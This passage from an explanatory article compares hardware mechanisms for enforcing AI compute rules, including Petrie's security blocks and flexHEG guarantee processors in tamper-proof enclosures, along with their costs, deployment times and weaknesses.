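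Petrie's paper presents a design, and there seems to be no public prototype of a security block, let alone a chip with thousands of them. Ansari's assessment, the main outside review, was based on the published description and gave the idea the same "requires R&D" rating as other licensing hardware. Ansari also sees a weakness in having the blocks exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

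### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would put such a boundary around the chip. A small guarantee processor would monitor what the accelerator does and check it against agreed rules, such as a maximum size for training runs. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. In their 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne favour placing the guarantee processor on the path that data takes in and out of the accelerator, so that it can inspect or block the traffic. The guarantee processor could replace the network card that connects each accelerator to the rest of the cluster.

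The enclosure could surround one chip or a whole rack. If inspectors visit regularly, it only has to show that somebody has opened it. To stop an owner who openly breaks the rules, it has to destroy the chip before he can reach the circuits. For example, the walls could contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical resistance changes if a drill cuts a wire, and sensors could measure that resistance. The enclosure could then release stored charge into the chip, or ignite a small amount of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. A battery keeps the sensors running when the owner disconnects the power.

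Banks and governments use small sealed devices to protect cryptographic keys. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the American standard, and nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls. It also needs repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected stops.

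False alarms would also be expensive. At one false alarm per chip every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million at the assumed price.

The table compares the flexHEG options with Petrie's security blocks. The times for firmware and retrofitted hardware assume that integration goes smoothly.

| Option | Protection against the owner | Time to deploy | Updates |
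|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the host, in a TEE | Weak against physical attack; can report use but not prevent it | Shortest | Easy |
| Firmware on existing components | Secure boot, but open to glitching and software flaws | 2–4 years | The manufacturer signs them |
| Added processor and enclosure | Better, but easier to disconnect than built-in hardware | 2–4 years | Agreed parties approve them |
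| Processor built into the accelerator, with an enclosure | Best of the flexHEG options | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips | Agreed parties can change the rules but not the circuits |
| Security blocks | Strong against attacks on single blocks; weak against shared design errors | Probably similar to a built-in processor | None |

The firmware estimate is longer than the one year Petrie gave for licensing alone, because flexHEG would also have to check what the chip is computing.

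Updates let governments change the rules as AI develops and engineers repair mistakes. Petrie and Aarne would enforce updates by having each licence specify the oldest software version that the guarantee processor may run. But a processor that accepts updates runs software, which can contain the same kinds of flaws as licensing firmware. The enclosure keeps out drills and probes, but it has to let data in, and a malformed message could exploit a memory error without disturbing the mesh. Anyone who controls enough of the approving parties' keys could also remove the rules.

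Early plans were more ambitious about physical security. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* described mechanisms that would resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries". In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that states can probably break the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Without that figure, which is c in the cost formula, nobody can yet calculate what an enclosure would add to the cost of a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne argue that the system only has to make cheating cost more than it is worth to most owners.

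Progress has also been slower than hoped. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* expected convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 if the work received enough support. The LessWrong forum post *can hardware save us from software* reports that an early prototype worked in a November 2024 demonstration and that flexHEG projects received about $4 million that month, but that no projects were active when the post was written. Petrie and Aarne describe an existing prototype that measures power use. It tests one way to monitor a chip, but not whether an enclosure can keep out a state attacker.

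### When hardware is worth the wait

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the January 2024 RAND paper that proposed offline licensing, has argued that software can achieve some of the aims of hardware mechanisms. He adds that hardware has an advantage only if its designers implement it correctly.

Software can be enough when the party that wants the limit controls the machine. A cloud company can close a customer's account, and the customer cannot undo this by attacking a chip in someone else's building. Ansari rates this kind of control as ready to use, although a customer can move to a provider in another country. Petrie and Aarne think software in a TEE may also be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. Neither control would stop a state that has the chips in its own data centre. In that case, the added security of new hardware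 could justify the extra years it takes to develop.

The flaw in the Nintendo Switch's boot ROM supports Heim's point about implementation. Petrie's blocks would be much simpler than a boot ROM, so engineers could check them more thoroughly, but an error in them would be just as permanent. A test chip with a few hundred blocks would let outside researchers attack the design before a manufacturer built it into a whole generation of accelerators.
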